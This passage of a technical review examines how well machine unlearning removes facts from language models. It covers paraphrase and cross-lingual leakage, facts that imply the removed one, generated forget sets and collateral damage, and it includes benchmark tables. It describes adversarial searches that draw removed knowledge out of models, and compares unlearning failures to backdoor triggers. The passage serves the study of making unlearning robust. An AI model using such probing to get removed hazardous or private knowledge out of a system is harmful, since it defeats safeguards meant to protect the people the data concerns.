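| Modal verb | "Which illness could doctors find in Verlind?" | 77.7 | 67.6 |
| Subordinate clause | "Which illness was it that doctors found in Verlind?" | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Sentence form | "Tell me which illness doctors found in Verlind." | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| Common synonym | "Which disease did doctors find in Verlind?" | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Synonym that fits the context | "Which condition did doctors find in Verlind?" | 53.0 | 45.7 |
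| Information spread over sentences | "Doctors examined Verlind. Which illness did they find?" | 37.3 | 44.2 |

Questions reworded by changing a modal verb still drew out the most removed information in all three models. But these questions were also the easiest before unlearning, and there were only 28 of them. The change in results after unlearning is more informative. Questions with a different structure became relatively better at drawing out the answer, while questions with a synonym became relatively worse. Unlearning seems to carry over to new words more easily than to new sentence structures, so developers who generate paraphrases should ask for new structures.

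### Choosing a few languages

Translating every request into 174 languages would be expensive, and the translations would be poor in some of them. Skow and colleagues therefore developed COVER, which chooses a few languages for the forget set. It needs only harmless questions from the retain set and works as follows:

1. Translate the harmless questions into every candidate language and record the model's activations for each version.
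2. For each pair of languages, measure how similar a question's activations are to those of its translation, and subtract their similarity to the closest unrelated question. The average is the margin $M_{s \to t}$, which is high when the model represents the same question in much the same way in languages s and t.
3. Score each possible set of languages S by how well it represents the languages it leaves out, T:

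$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

4. Unlearn in the languages of the set with the highest score.

The full version replaces this score with one learned from the results of earlier unlearning runs, but in four of six tests it chose the same languages as the simple rule.

In these tests, each model had learned TOFU in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. COVER chose three of these languages for SimNPO's forget examples. Average residual access (R) in the languages without forget examples was 7.8 to 27.3 per cent lower than with an average set of three languages. R was still between 0.27 and 0.45, so a good deal remained accessible. With Llama, reusing the set that had worked best for an earlier request did at least as well as COVER.

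The measure also makes some choices look better than they are, because it leaves out the languages that supply the forget examples. In another group of six languages, Japanese was the worst single choice for all three models, yet in one full run of the experiment it was in the best set of three languages for each model. Japanese may help removal reach the other languages when combined with the right ones. But if removal in other languages rarely reaches Japanese, choosing it also excludes a difficult language from the test.

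Scores for all six languages avoid this problem. For one model, on requests from LUME, a benchmark of invented stories and biographies, COVER's advantage was 4.8 percentage points across all six languages, compared with 8.7 in the omitted languages. When models wrote answers freely in all six languages, COVER lowered the share of answers that fully disclosed a forgotten fact from 27–29 per cent to about 25 or 26 per cent. For two of the models, choosing the three languages that worked best individually did no better than choosing arbitrary sets, perhaps because those three covered many of the same languages.

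The gains were smaller on real news, tested with 100 documents that had human translations in eight languages. COVER reduced residual access by 6.1 per cent for Tiny Aya and 2.6 per cent for Qwen when the prompt was the beginning of a document, and by 2.0 and 0.9 per cent, respectively, when it came from the middle. Both models' text on retained documents also became less accurate, and Tiny Aya's declined more. For a newspaper article about Verlind, the choice of languages may matter much less than the results on TOFU suggest.

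The researchers also gave some of the chosen languages more weight in the forget loss. With Qwen, this lowered full disclosure from 34 to 26 per cent without producing more gibberish. With Llama, disclosure fell from 32 to 26 per cent, but gibberish rose from 6 to 18 per cent.

### Does every language do more damage?

Skow and colleagues conclude that unlearning in every language does more damage. These are the averages over nine models, each of which had learned the facts in six languages:

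| Languages in the forget set | Answers that fully disclose a fact (%) | Gibberish in answers about forgotten facts (%) | Fall in the probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6 | 12.9 | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 | 0.130 |

Using all six languages removed the most knowledge and produced the most gibberish, but it harmed retained answers no more than using English alone. Using the best three languages harmed them less, though the researchers chose that set after seeing the results, partly for how well it preserved retained knowledge. The extra damage therefore mainly affects the model's responses to questions about forgotten facts. A developer who cares most about secrecy might reasonably accept more gibberish in those responses.

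### Facts that imply the forgotten one

Even if no wording in any language elicits the target fact directly, a model can still reveal it through other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example with an invented family. A developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still outputs that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can infer the removed fact.

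They call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows from the remaining facts under a given set of rules. To achieve this, a developer has to break every chain that leads to it. Forgetting either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father would break the chain above, so there can be several minimal sets of facts to remove. They scored each method by how much of the best-matching minimal set it had removed:

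$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

U is the set of facts the model has lost, and U\* stands for any of the minimal sets. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still knows.

Their dataset had 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for inferring relationships. They unlearned 55 facts one at a time, using four methods on four models. No method reached an average of 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which had an average accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8. Any recall below 1 means that at least one chain of inference to the fact remains.

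These results are harsh partly because the forget set contained only the target fact. It did not identify which other facts to remove, and deeply unlearning one fact could require removing more than ten. Even a reference model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would fail if it had learned who her husband was and who Wyatt's father was.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem with real-world facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which shares its title with the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues. They unlearned 200 facts from a public knowledge base in each of two models and collected related facts that remained in the models. They then used another language model to judge whether each unlearned fact followed from the related ones. In most cases, taking related facts into account lowered the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20 per cent.

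Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem. One method's score fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a drop of 74 per cent, but it had hardly removed anything to begin with. A more useful case is NPO on Llama 3 8B, whose score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 while the model kept 94 per cent of its answers to neighbouring questions. The judge also accepted fairly loose inferences, such as that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto because the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building. That inference is plausible, but the owner could have hired another architect.

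### Removing everything about a person

One way to leave no supporting facts is to remove everything the model knows about someone. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, do this with a model-editing method:

1. Collect facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, turn them into sentences and have a language model paraphrase them.
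2. Keep the sentences whose activations best represent the whole collection.
3. For each sentence, calculate a small change to the activations that makes the model answer "unknown". A penalty keeps the changed activations close to the average for the earlier sentences.
4. Convert these changes into a single update to the model's weights.

They found that about 70 statements were enough. They describe these as 5 variations on each of 10 aspects of a person, such as a birthday, but that makes only 50, and they don't explain the other 20. They seem to have chosen 70 after trying between 20 and 100 statements, because it gave the best balance between forgetting the person and keeping neighbouring knowledge.

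They also had ChatGPT write 70 statements for each of ten people. The next table compares these with 70 Wikidata statements per person. The Wikidata figures are ranges over four runs with the statements in different orders. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the right answers Llama 3 8B still gave.

| Test | Before | Wikidata statements | ChatGPT statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 85.6 | 11.6–15.9 | 13.5 |
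| Questions | 71.5 | 6.5–8.3 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial prompts | 75.3 | 18.6–20.8 | 18.8 |
| Neighbouring facts, fill in the blank | 93.4 | 53.7–59.4 | 72.7 |
| Neighbouring facts, questions | 82.0 | 48.1–51.0 | 67.7 |

ChatGPT's statements removed nearly as much and did less damage to neighbouring facts. The runs may not have used the same people, so the smaller damage needs confirmation. Still, a developer probably doesn't need a database entry to remove facts about a well-known person. Obscure people are a harder case, because ChatGPT may have little information about them or generate false statements.

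The removal carried over less well to other languages. In a larger test with 100 people, the score on simple questions fell from 0.72 to 0.09, while that on cross-lingual questions fell only from 0.46 to 0.23. Han and colleagues also report good preservation of neighbouring knowledge, but in their own results the score for neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 72.2, which was lower than with any of the three other editing methods they tried.

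Removing one person can also damage what the model knows about others. In a test that removed five people in succession, the model's score on Jackie Chan fell from 0.79 to 0.57 after researchers removed Bruce Lee. When they then removed Jackie Chan, the score on the next person, listed only as Warren, fell from 0.76 to 0.26. Removing everything about Verlind would also go far beyond his request, since he wants customers to find his bakery.

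### How far should the examples reach?

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for a forget set between one with only the target, which removes too little, and one with everything about the person, which removes too much. In their example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can be inferred from both being children of Arthur and Molly.

Their method, DUMIC, first asks the model for facts that connect the two people. It also decodes names from the model's internal activations that don't appear in its replies. Another language model then checks which chains of facts really support the target. Finally, DUMIC chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain:

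$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

C must contain at least one fact from each chain, and u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The rule therefore tends to select facts with lower confidence for removal, and these join the target in the forget set.

The researchers used 100 Harry Potter facts as targets and compared three forget sets. In each cell below, the first number is how much unlearning weakened the chains, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of neighbouring questions whose answers stayed the same.

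| Model and method | Target only | All supporting facts | DUMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, NPO with retain loss | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B, NPO with retain loss | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

Adding every supporting fact weakened the chains most but ruined Gemma's knowledge of neighbouring facts. Gradient ascent's perfect score on Gemma means little, because any wrong answer in a chain counts as breaking it, and a badly damaged model gets everything wrong. DUMIC worked best on Qwen when NPO had a retain loss. On Gemma, it protected neighbouring facts but left the chains fairly strong. DUMIC also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, its average score for weakening chains fell from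 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

One chain about Verlind might consist of "Verlind gave up driving because of his seizures" and "Epilepsy causes recurrent seizures". The model is surely more confident of the medical fact, so DUMIC would correctly remove the one about driving. But the model can be less confident of the more important fact. If it knew that Verlind took a certain rare drug and was less sure that the drug treats epilepsy, DUMIC would remove the fact that the drug treats epilepsy, which other patients may need.

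Neighbouring facts can also go into the retain set. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) combine NPO on direct questions about the target with a retain loss on ten related facts. With Mistral 7B, adding the related facts raised the score for retained knowledge from 0.72 with NPO alone to 0.84, and the model still forgot the answers to direct and reworded questions almost completely. But forgetting on reversed questions fell from 0.73 to 0.56. With Llama 3 8B, forgetting improved on every kind of question, while retained knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.70. Dahal and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so some of these differences may reflect how strongly each method's training changed the model.

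The method selects related facts by their closeness to the target, so it may select facts that imply the target. Training the model to keep such a fact would also preserve a way to infer the target. The test of retained knowledge can't measure how much this matters, because it includes only facts from which the target can't be inferred within three steps.

Generated examples could sometimes separate the harmless part of a fact from the revealing part. For example, a developer could put "Verlind gave up driving because of his seizures" in the forget set and "Verlind gave up driving in 2014" in the retain set. This might work better than keeping or removing the whole fact, but the two sentences share so many words that unlearning the first could easily damage the model's knowledge of the second.

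## What can the added examples damage?

Added examples can damage knowledge related to the target, the model's general abilities and the quality of its writing. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, unlearning with reworded questions left more of the model's other knowledge intact. The risk seems greatest when the added text covers more than the target or states things the model never learned.

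### Nearby knowledge

After a developer removes biosecurity knowledge from a model, a medical student should still be able to ask it about ordinary biology. Zhu and colleagues checked this with MMLU's college biology and college medicine questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which would be about 25 with guessing.

| Model and method | Forget set | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine |
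|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama, ELM | Textbooks | 45.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Llama, ELM | Expert | 56.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama, RR | Textbooks | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama, RR | Expert | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B, before | | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Mistral, ELM | Textbooks | 34.0 | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| Mistral, ELM | Expert | 32.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Mistral, RR | Textbooks | 31.8 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
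| Mistral, RR | Expert | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 |

ELM with the textbooks lowered Llama's medicine score by 24 points, almost as much as it lowered the score on hazardous questions. RR with the same textbooks lowered Llama's scores by only one point in biology and three in medicine, and it removed more of the hazardous knowledge. On Mistral, RR did little damage with the expert set and much more with the textbooks. Generated text can therefore do less or more damage than expert text, even with the same method.

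The table omits RMU because the MMLU scores printed for it don't match the summary figures beside them and seem to belong to the wrong model. The same problem makes the RMU comparison with Xu and colleagues' results less certain. The figures for Llama with ELM and textbooks also need some caution, because its scores on the three general tests imply an average loss of 16 per cent, but the paper reports 6.

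The textbooks' chapters for schoolchildren probably cause some of the damage, because they explain general science that the model should keep. Little in the retain set protects college biology, and the general tests used to choose the settings cover little of it.

The filtered documents were much too broad a forget set. After RR with them, Mistral scored 25 per cent in college biology and 22.5 per cent in college medicine, no better than guessing.

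A narrower set of examples can remove hazardous knowledge about as well with less damage. In cybersecurity, RR brought Mistral's score on hazardous questions close to chance whether it used the textbooks, the expert set or the list of key facts. Mistral's score on ordinary computer security questions fell from 66 per cent to 34 with the textbooks, 26 with the expert set and 52 with the key facts.

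Generated examples of what to keep offer a partial remedy. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGE, a system that needs only the name of the person to forget. It asks the model about that person several times and notes which people, places and works recur in the answers. It uses these to write forget-set questions whose answer is the person, such as Taylor Swift, and neighbour questions whose answer is somebody related, such as Ed Sheeran.

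They compared these neighbour questions with retain data based on Wikipedia, using Llama 2 7B and eight famous people. The model scored 0.690 on neighbouring facts before unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference, it scored 0.564 with the Wikipedia data and 0.584 with the generated neighbours. With a different retain loss, the scores were 0.603 and 0.616. In both cases, the generated neighbours prevented about 15 per cent of the drop that occurred with the Wikipedia data, but forgetting was very slightly weaker.

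### General usefulness

Xu and colleagues removed the Harry Potter novels from a model and measured how well it still answered questions about material it should keep. The retrained reference model scored 74.5 on these questions. Two of the methods below use a KL penalty as the retain loss. This penalty grows as the model's predictions on the retain set move away from the original model's.

| Method | Novels | Textbooks | BiForget |
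|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 14.49 | 9.33 | 20.77 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 11.98 | 9.23 | 20.71 |
| OBLIVIATE | 9.05 | 5.58 | 15.58 |

The method determined whether the model kept any knowledge, since NPO without a penalty preserved none with any forget set. With a penalty, the choice of forget set more than doubled the score. But even the best combination preserved only 28 per cent of the reference model's knowledge, so the model was still badly damaged.

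The size of the forget set may explain much of the difference. BiForget's set has 4,122 chunks of text, the novels 8,401 and the textbooks 20,806. In all three rows with scores above zero, the smaller set did less damage. If each model made the same number of passes through its set, the textbooks led to about five times as many weight updates as BiForget's text. A comparison with equal numbers of updates would show whether the content also matters.

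In other cases, the choice of forget set alone can determine whether a model remains usable. When Zhu and colleagues used RR to remove biosecurity knowledge from Mistral, the model's MMLU score hardly changed with the expert set (59.6 to 59.4 per cent), but it fell to 47.7 with the textbooks and 28.6 with the filtered documents. A developer can't assume that a method that works well with one forget set will work well with another.

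### Fluency

An edited model can give the right answers to test questions and still write badly. Gangadhar and Stratos measured fluency by the entropy of the short word sequences in the model's text:

$$-\sum_k f(k)\,\log f(k)$$

Here f(k) is the share of all the sequences that are sequence k. Text that keeps repeating itself contains few different sequences, so it scores low. They also measured consistency, the similarity of the model's text to a reference text. These are the results after 10,000 CounterFact edits:

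| Version | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 626.1 | 31.0 |
| Loss on the answer only | 563.6 | 6.1 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases and unrelated facts | 352.0 | 5.2 |
| The same, with Wikipedia text | 609.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 619.9 | 40.1 |

The paraphrases did little harm. The large drop came when the researchers added the unrelated facts, which also nearly doubled locality. Consistency had already collapsed when they restricted the loss to the answer, before they added any examples.

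The likely reason is that an answer-only loss trains the model only to produce a word or two after each prompt, not to continue a longer text. The 200,000 unrelated facts have the same form, so they more than double the amount of this training. They reinforce the model's knowledge of other subjects, but not its ability to write a paragraph.

Gangadhar and Stratos restored most of the lost fluency by also training on random Wikipedia passages, with a weight of 0.1 on the prediction error for those passages and 0.9 on the editing loss. This lowered the combined edit score only from 86.5 to 84.8.

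The repaired model may still not write as though the edits were true. Its consistency only returned to the unedited model's level, whereas MEMIT's consistency rose well above that level. Fluency is also a narrow measure, because a model can write varied sentences but still be unable to reason or translate. Gangadhar and Stratos left preserving such abilities to later work.

The closest parallel in unlearning comes from Skow and colleagues, who found gibberish in answers about forgotten facts. The gibberish was more common when they ran unlearning in all six languages.

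### Harmless questions that contain forget-set words

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single word from the forget set can make unlearned models fail questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. For example, a model might fail to name the largest planet when one of the wrong options is "SARS-CoV-2", even though such an odd option should, if anything, make the question easier.

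When one wrong option in each MMLU question was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set, accuracy fell by 19 per cent for RMU and by an average of 23 per cent for RMU and two of its variants. For six methods based on NPO, SimNPO or DPO, the average fall was about 43 per cent, even though each had a retain loss.

They explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain trigger. RMU's training never teaches the model to disturb its activations only when the text is about biosecurity, so the model can learn the simpler rule of reacting to particular words in that text. A harmless question containing one of those words then disturbs the activations in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, RMU models became more fragile as the engineers pushed the activations harder.

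Dang and colleagues' remedy, random noise augmentation, changes only the retain loss. It adds a little random noise to the frozen copy's activations that the model learns to match at one layer, to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in ordinary text. The method needs no extra examples and almost no extra computing.

They also estimate how likely the noise is to cancel the effect of a trigger word on a given prediction:

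$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g'\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, and ν is the variance of the added noise. The gradients g′ and g measure how sensitive the prediction error is to the activations, with and without the word. If the two variances are equal and the two gradients are equal, P is about 35 per cent. Quadrupling ν raises P to 42 per cent, but no amount of noise can raise it above 50 per cent.

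This theory does not fit well with the backdoor explanation, because it assumes that the disturbance is random and centred on zero, whereas RMU pushes activations in one fixed direction. The experiments are better evidence. Noise recovered an average of 66 per cent of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants, and 52 per cent for the other methods. The results ranged from 18.5 per cent for one version of NPO to 91.4 per cent for one version of DPO, and the figure for RMU itself was only 34 per cent. On eight other tests, scores usually changed by less than a point, and the largest loss was 2.6 points. Too much noise made the models worse again.

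More generated text might add trigger words, but this is an inference, because Dang and colleagues didn't vary the size of the forget set. A scientific paper is full of specialised terms, while a school textbook about biosecurity also uses everyday words such as "vaccine", "hospital" and "quarantine". If these words appear often in the forget set and rarely in the retain set, the model may learn to react to them. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in their study of noisy forget sets that RMU worked about as well with only the key terms of each passage.

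Paraphrases could also have the opposite effect. If twenty sentences about Tomas Verlind's diagnosis vary the verbs and the words for his job, each of those words becomes a less useful signal, and the model may react mainly to his name. The outcome probably depends on whether the added text introduces new topics or only new wordings. Researchers could test this by unlearning with small and large generated sets for the same number of steps, then inserting words that occur only in the large set into harmless questions.

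### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

A multiple-choice test may not reveal that a model can no longer write a sensible answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such failures, which they call knowledge holes. A question reveals a knowledge hole if it is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

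They searched in two ways. First, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model fails. The question writer earned the highest reward when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish, and extra reward for varied questions.

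Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage that received the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. Before unlearning, this percentage was 1 per cent or less in every case.

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Useless answers, keyword questions | Useless answers, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 98.7 |
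| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 89.4 |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. RMU was used to unlearn biology texts, while the other methods were used to unlearn 50 examples of harmful advice about subjects such as drugs and weapons, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

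RMU failed 74 of 75 questions (98.7 per cent), but the search had kept those questions because the model failed them. They prove that such failures exist but don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The keyword questions are a fairer sample because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. RMU still failed 48 of those 105 questions, while its MMLU score fell by about one point.

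Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the generated questions it had failed. They did this in two ways, and both restored good answers to the keyword questions but also brought back harmful answers to the harmful requests. Harmful answers made up 10 per cent of its responses to those requests after ordinary training, and 90 per cent after training to match the original model's output.

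In a second attempt, they put failed questions into the retain set, repeated the unlearning from the start, and searched for new failures. Over three rounds the harmful answers did not return, but the new searches still found questions on which the model gave useless answers 87 to 95 per cent of the time. On the keyword questions, the share of useless answers fell from 38.5 per cent to 8, rose to 65, then fell to 28. The retain set included 100 of these 161 questions, so the model often failed even on questions in that set. The new retain set also replaced most of the original one, which may have caused some of the new failures.

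These experiments don't compare generated forget sets with others, so it is unclear whether generated text makes the holes larger. But they show that a small fall in MMLU is weak evidence that a forget set is safe. The problem also extends to models that accept pictures. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines holes in these models as lost abilities on harmless inputs whose internal representations are close to those of the forget set, and tests for them with harmless images and questions.

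### Claims the model never learned

A language model asked to write about an obscure person will probably make things up. If those inventions enter the forget set, the unlearning method tries to remove knowledge the model never had. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect of this on 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. They taught a model 10 facts about each author, then used gradient ascent to unlearn 5 of those facts, either alone or together with 5 facts the model had never seen.

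After 60 steps, the probability of the right answer to the 5 known facts had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.31 without the unseen facts and 0.29 with them. For other authors, whom the model should have remembered, it had fallen to 0.66 without the unseen facts and 0.41 with them. Adding the unseen facts caused a good deal of extra damage and almost no extra forgetting of the known facts. It only slightly reduced the overlap in wording between the model's answers about the other authors and the right answers, from 0.64 to 0.61.

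Kim and colleagues trace the damage to the gradients. To a first approximation, one step of size η changes the retain loss by

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\,\frac{|K|}{|F|}\,\langle g_K, g_r\rangle + \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,\langle g_N, g_r\rangle$$

The forget set contained both known facts and facts the model had never learned. The average gradient on each group was compared with the average gradient on the retain set by taking their dot product, which was much larger for the never-learned facts. The gradient on a known fact is partly specific to that fact. The weights don't store a never-learned fact, so gradient ascent can make it less probable only by changing things the model uses elsewhere, such as how it phrases an answer.

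NPO's design doesn't solve this problem, because its weight W starts at 1 for both invented and real facts.

Kim and colleagues measured what share of the items in each set were facts that had never been learned. The share was 91 per cent when a language model simply recalled what it could about TOFU's fictional authors, 68 per cent for a set built with an earlier benchmark's procedure, and 54 per cent for their own system, CONFS. TOFU is an extreme case because its authors don't exist outside the benchmark, but a baker who appears in only one newspaper article is a similar case.

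CONFS prompts the model for information about a person, splits the answers into single facts and prompts it with follow-up questions. It then tests each fact by querying the model several times, and discards the facts that the model's answers contradict too often. With gradient ascent, this filter raised the probability of the retained answers from 0.59 to 0.62 and hardly affected forgetting. With NPO, it increased retention but reduced forgetting, and with gradient difference it lowered retention from 0.89 to 0.78.

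Mismatched facts can't be the only cause of damage, either. With gradient ascent, unlearning on TOFU's original questions left a score of 0.33 on the retained answers, lower than with any generated set, even though the model had learned every fact in the original questions. The original questions and answers may do more harm because they share many stock phrases with those the model should keep.

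An experiment with MAGE seems to contradict the warning about invented facts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each question-and-answer pair in MAGE's forget sets for famous people as correct or incorrect. They then ran unlearning with mixtures ranging from entirely incorrect to entirely correct, and the results hardly changed.

The two findings are compatible, because a false claim can still be something the model has learned. MAGE keeps only names that recur in the model's own answers, so its errors are often ones the model makes repeatedly. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep such errors in CONFS too, since the model would repeat them to a user. The form of MAGE's questions probably matters as well, because the answer is always the target's name and the loss covers only the answer. Even if a question about Taylor Swift names the wrong album, training on it still teaches the model not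 to answer "Taylor Swift".

Errors should matter more when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to epilepsy, Verlind's true diagnosis, and 20 per cent to asthma, and the forget set contains a faulty paraphrase that gives asthma as his illness. Gradient ascent on that paraphrase lowers the probability of "asthma". If it falls to zero and the other answers gain in proportion, epilepsy rises to 62.5 per cent, so the model becomes more likely to reveal the true diagnosis. Xu and colleagues list such drift in meaning among the limitations of BiForget. Checking every paraphrase of a single sentence against the original takes little work, but thousands of generated textbook passages have no original to check against.
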